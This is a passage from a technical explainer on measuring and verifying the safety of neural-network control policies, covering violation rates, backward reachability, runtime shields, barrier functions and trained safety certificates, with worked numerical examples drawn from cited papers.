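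Suppose that $x_1$ in the two-unit network is speed, as a share of the maximum. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so an engineer who measures braking distance instead uses $g(x_1) = x_1^2$. This weights each state by $2x_1$, like the state density in the earlier example, so the rate again rises from 31% to 52%. If $x_1$ is braking distance and the engineer switches to speed, $g(x_1) = \sqrt{x_1}$ and the rate falls to 17%. The policy and its unsafe states are the same in all three cases. Changing the units in these ways also curves the region's slanted sides, so the region is a union of polytopes only in the network's input units or affine transformations of them.

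The rate depends on the choice of domain, whose volume is the denominator. If the domain of the two-unit network also includes the square to its left, where $x_1$ runs from −1 to 0, the rate falls to 15.6%, because every added state is safe. If it instead includes the square to the right, where $x_1$ runs from 1 to 2, the rate rises to 65.6%, because every added state is unsafe.

The quantitative properties that Zhang and colleagues verify also depend on the region over which they are measured. In their parking example, the network should choose the first lot in at least 90% of the square that this lot occupies. A perfect network chooses it in 100% of that square, but in only 25% of the whole grid of four lots.

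### Weighting states by how often they occur

If a density $\rho$ describes how often each state occurs, its integral over the polytopes of the unsafe region is the probability of an unsafe decision. This probability does not depend on the units of the state variables, as long as $\rho$ is rescaled when the units change. In the table above, $\rho$ is 1.98 in the left half and 0.02 in the right half. The small box is in the left half and has volume $1/32$, so its probability is $1.98/32 = 6.19\%$.

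The volume also bounds the probability of an unsafe decision when the density is only roughly known. If no state is more than $c$ times as likely as under the uniform distribution, that probability is at most $c$ times the violation rate. With $c = 1.98$, this bound is exact for the small box but gives 61.9% for the two-unit network, whose true probability is 0.625%. The bound is more useful for very small regions. With a violation rate of $10^{-6}$ and $c = 1{,}000$, the probability is at most 0.1%.

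The density usually comes from recorded runs, which may not match later use. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, train a generative network on the states a policy encounters, and sample whole runs to bound the probability of a violation. They warn that the states in training and deployment can differ, which makes such bounds loose, but their own guarantee assumes that the sampled runs represent deployment.

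Reporting the volume alongside the weighted probability, which describes risk under the expected conditions, avoids relying entirely on that assumption. The volume shows how much of the domain could lead to unsafe behavior if those conditions change.

### From one decision to a whole run

Even the weighted probability doesn't determine how many runs contain an unsafe decision. Suppose 0.625% of decisions are unsafe and each run has 100 decisions. If the decisions are independent, 47% of runs contain at least one unsafe decision. If one run in 160 stays in the unsafe region throughout and the others never enter it, only 0.625% of runs contain one.

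To find out which states lead to harm, one can work backwards from the harmful states. Suppose that the robot with the two-unit network hits a wall when $x_1$ reaches 1. Driving forward increases $x_1$ by $1/8$, and stopping leaves the state unchanged. The states from which the robot hits the wall after exactly $k$ steps are then:

| Steps | States | Area | Smallest box around them | Box area / true area |
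|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7/8 \le x_1 < 1$ | $1/8$ | $1/8$ | 1 |
| 2 | $3/4 \le x_1 < 7/8$ | $1/8$ | $1/8$ | 1 |
| 3 | unsafe states with $5/8 \le x_1 < 3/4$ | $3/64$ | $1/8$ | 2.7 |
| 4 | unsafe states with $1/2 \le x_1 < 5/8$ | $1/64$ | $1/8$ | 8 |

The areas add up to $5/16$, so every unsafe state leads to a collision. The match between the unsafe region and the states that lead to a collision depends on the robot's brakes. If a stopping robot still slid forward by 0.01 per step, it would hit the wall from every state in the square within 100 steps, but the unsafe region and its volume would be the same.

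In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) define the backprojection set as the states from which a policy leads to a target set. The backreachable set is larger because it contains every state from which some allowed action leads to the target. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead uses "backward reachable set" for the states from which the policy itself leads to the target.

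Affine dynamics keep these sets polytopes for the same reason that affine layers do. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) considers systems in which the next state is $Ax + Bu + q$, where $u$ is a continuous action such as an acceleration. While the activation pattern $a$ is fixed, a ReLU policy gives $u = M_a x + c_a$. If the target is $\{x : Hx \le k\}$, the states that reach it in one step satisfy

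$$H(A + BM_a)\,x \;\le\; k - H(Bc_a + q),$$

together with the inequalities for the pattern and the domain. These states form a polytope or the empty set. Repeating the calculation for every pattern and every polytope in the result gives the two-step set, and so on.

Joseph Vincent and Mac Schwager developed an exact method in 2021. Rober and colleagues, who note that this method is limited to ReLU networks, compute outer boxes instead. For each step, they first ignore the network and use the limits on the actions to find a box around the backreachable set. They then compute linear bounds on the network over that box. Finally, they minimise and maximise each state variable among the states that could still reach the target. With linear dynamics, this takes two linear programs for each variable, step and part of the box, or 2,400 for six variables, ten steps and 20 parts. For nonlinear dynamics,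 they put piecewise-linear bounds on the dynamics and solve mixed-integer programs, which take longer.

Errors can compound if each step starts from the previous box. Suppose the state has two variables, each step rotates it by 45 degrees, and the target is a square with sides parallel to the axes. The true set is always a square of the same size, but drawing a new box at each step doubles the area. After ten steps, the box has 1,024 times the area of the true set. Rober and colleagues call this the concrete approach. Their symbolic approach keeps the constraints of all steps and draws a box only at the end. The ten rotations add up to 450 degrees, which leaves the square's sides parallel to the axes again, so the final box is exact. Keeping all the constraints makes the optimisation problems larger and slower to solve, so Rober and colleagues also combine the two approaches.

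Outer sets are the right kind for avoiding harm, because if none of them contains a starting state, no run from that state reaches the harmful states within the computed number of steps. They can also work where forward analysis fails. For example, if some runs pass above an obstacle and others below it, a forward analysis that encloses all future positions in a single convex set will include the obstacle. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) computes inner sets, which can be used to prove that a robot reaches its goal but can miss states that lead to a collision.

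*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) states that no scalable algorithm solves the multi-step problem directly. Its method finds an outer box, then searches the box for the largest part whose next states all provably lie in the target, which gives an inner set. *The FABRIC Strategy* uses outer sets for states that may reach the target and inner sets for states that must.

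Forward methods also trade off speed against accuracy. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) bounds one step at a time instead of all steps at once. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) reports large gains in speed and precision for nonlinear systems, but its method handles only ReLU networks and certain kinds of dynamics.

### Ranking policies

The violation rate is enough to rank policies that have all failed the yes/no test, and it can be estimated from random states alone. Separating rates of 2% and 30% takes a few dozen samples per policy. For rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, it takes about 39,000 samples per policy just to reduce the 95% margin on the difference to 0.2 percentage points. Sampling error usually matters little here, because it is most likely to reverse the order of two policies with similar rates. Weighting the states wrongly can matter more. It makes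 the small box look ten times safer than the two-unit network, when it is actually ten times more dangerous.

### Running a shield only where it is needed

A shield is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues found that a shield eliminated collisions for their five policies in Particle World, but decisions took 31 to 40 times as much computing time. The shield overrode only 5 to 11% of the actions.

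Their method determines in advance where the shield can stay off. ε-ProVe first divides the domain into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that may be unsafe, which took 4 to 8 minutes per policy. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, then checks the probably safe boxes and moves any with a counterexample to the second group. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours. The second group contained about 60,000 boxes on average, so the method merges them into fewer, larger regions that also include some safe states. At run time, the shield is active only inside these regions.

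| Task (five policies each) | Time with the shield active | Computing time, shield always on | Computing time, shield restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 × | 13–22 × |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 × | 1.5–3.6 × |

The restricted shield depends on where the regions are, not on their volume. A safe state inside a region only causes an unnecessary check. An unsafe state outside the regions is much worse, because the shield stays off there and nothing corrects the action. Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier on Mapless Navigation to save time, so on that task the restricted shield has only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee.

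The size of the unsafe regions doesn't necessarily predict how often the shield intervenes. Even the time a policy spends in these regions is a poor guide. In Particle World, one policy spent 44.5% of its time there, the most of the five policies, but needed the fewest interventions and had the second-lowest collision rate without a shield.

### Barrier functions from enumerated regions

A control barrier function $h$ is at least zero in safe states. The controller allows only actions for which $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$, where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it can fall, so it never becomes negative.

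In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) build a control barrier function for a wheeled robot and an aquatic drone. They record the states that led to collisions in training, use ε-ProVe to find the unsafe regions around each one, and remove these regions from the set of safe states. When the policy chooses an action that violates the barrier condition, an optimiser finds the smallest correction to the action's speed and turning rate that satisfies the condition.

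The method needs the location of the regions. The published formula for the barrier function represents each region only by its centre, so even the region's shape has no direct effect. Probably because of a misprint, the formula also makes the required distance from an obstacle grow with the square of the robot's distance from that centre, so the robot would need the most clearance far from the danger.

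Marzari and colleagues call the approach conservative because labelling a safe area as unsafe is acceptable, while the reverse would compromise safety. But if only the boxes that ε-ProVe lists as unsafe are removed, any unsafe states it missed remain in the safe set. Keeping only the boxes it lists as safe would be more cautious, although these can also contain a few unsafe states.

In simulation, the barrier eliminated collisions in 100 runs. On a real wheeled robot, it raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100% and lowered the collision rate from 24.9% to zero, averaged over ten runs. If the runs were independent, these results are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with true collision rates of up to 3% in simulation and 26% on the robot.

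### Training safety certificates

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* deals with safety over an unlimited number of steps. The certificate is a network $V$, and the states with $V(x) \le 0$ form the certified region. Every state in it must satisfy the safety constraint, and the next state must also be in the region. The set of violations is therefore

$$\{x : V(x) \le 0 \text{ and } \max(h(x),\, V(f(x))) > 0\},$$

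where $f(x)$ is the next state under a fixed backup policy. In this paper, unlike in the barrier method, $h(x)$ is positive when a state breaks the constraint.

The program trains $V$ on violations from tree boxes, and then a formal verifier checks $V$. The table compares the results with those of the earlier method, which searches near individual states. The backup policy stays safe for 100 steps from some states, and the certified share is the fraction of these states that the certified region contains.

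| Task | State variables | Certified share, earlier method | Certified share, boxes | Seconds, earlier method | Seconds, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
| Racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | over 9,000 | 1,729 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

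Each figure averages three training runs, and the times varied widely between runs. Among the tasks that both methods solved, the robot arm had the clearest gain in certified share. For the pole on a cart, the boxes fit the curved boundaries poorly, and the certified share was slightly lower than with the earlier method, but the difference was well within the variation between runs. The program certified the robot arm in about 2,100 training steps when it drew states from the boxes, but failed to certify it within 5,000 steps when it drew them uniformly from the whole domain.

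This use needs both location and volume, though neither has to be exact. The program uses the location to choose where to draw states, and the volume to decide when the boxes cover enough of the violations. A missed region adds training and verification time but can't lead to a false certificate.

The certificate can also act as a shield. If the policy's action would lead out of the certified region, the backup policy takes over. In five simulated races with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time, the backup policy alone crashed four times, and the shielded controller never crashed. At 95% confidence, five runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 45%. The formal guarantee holds only if the learned model matches the car exactly under the backup policy throughout the certified region.
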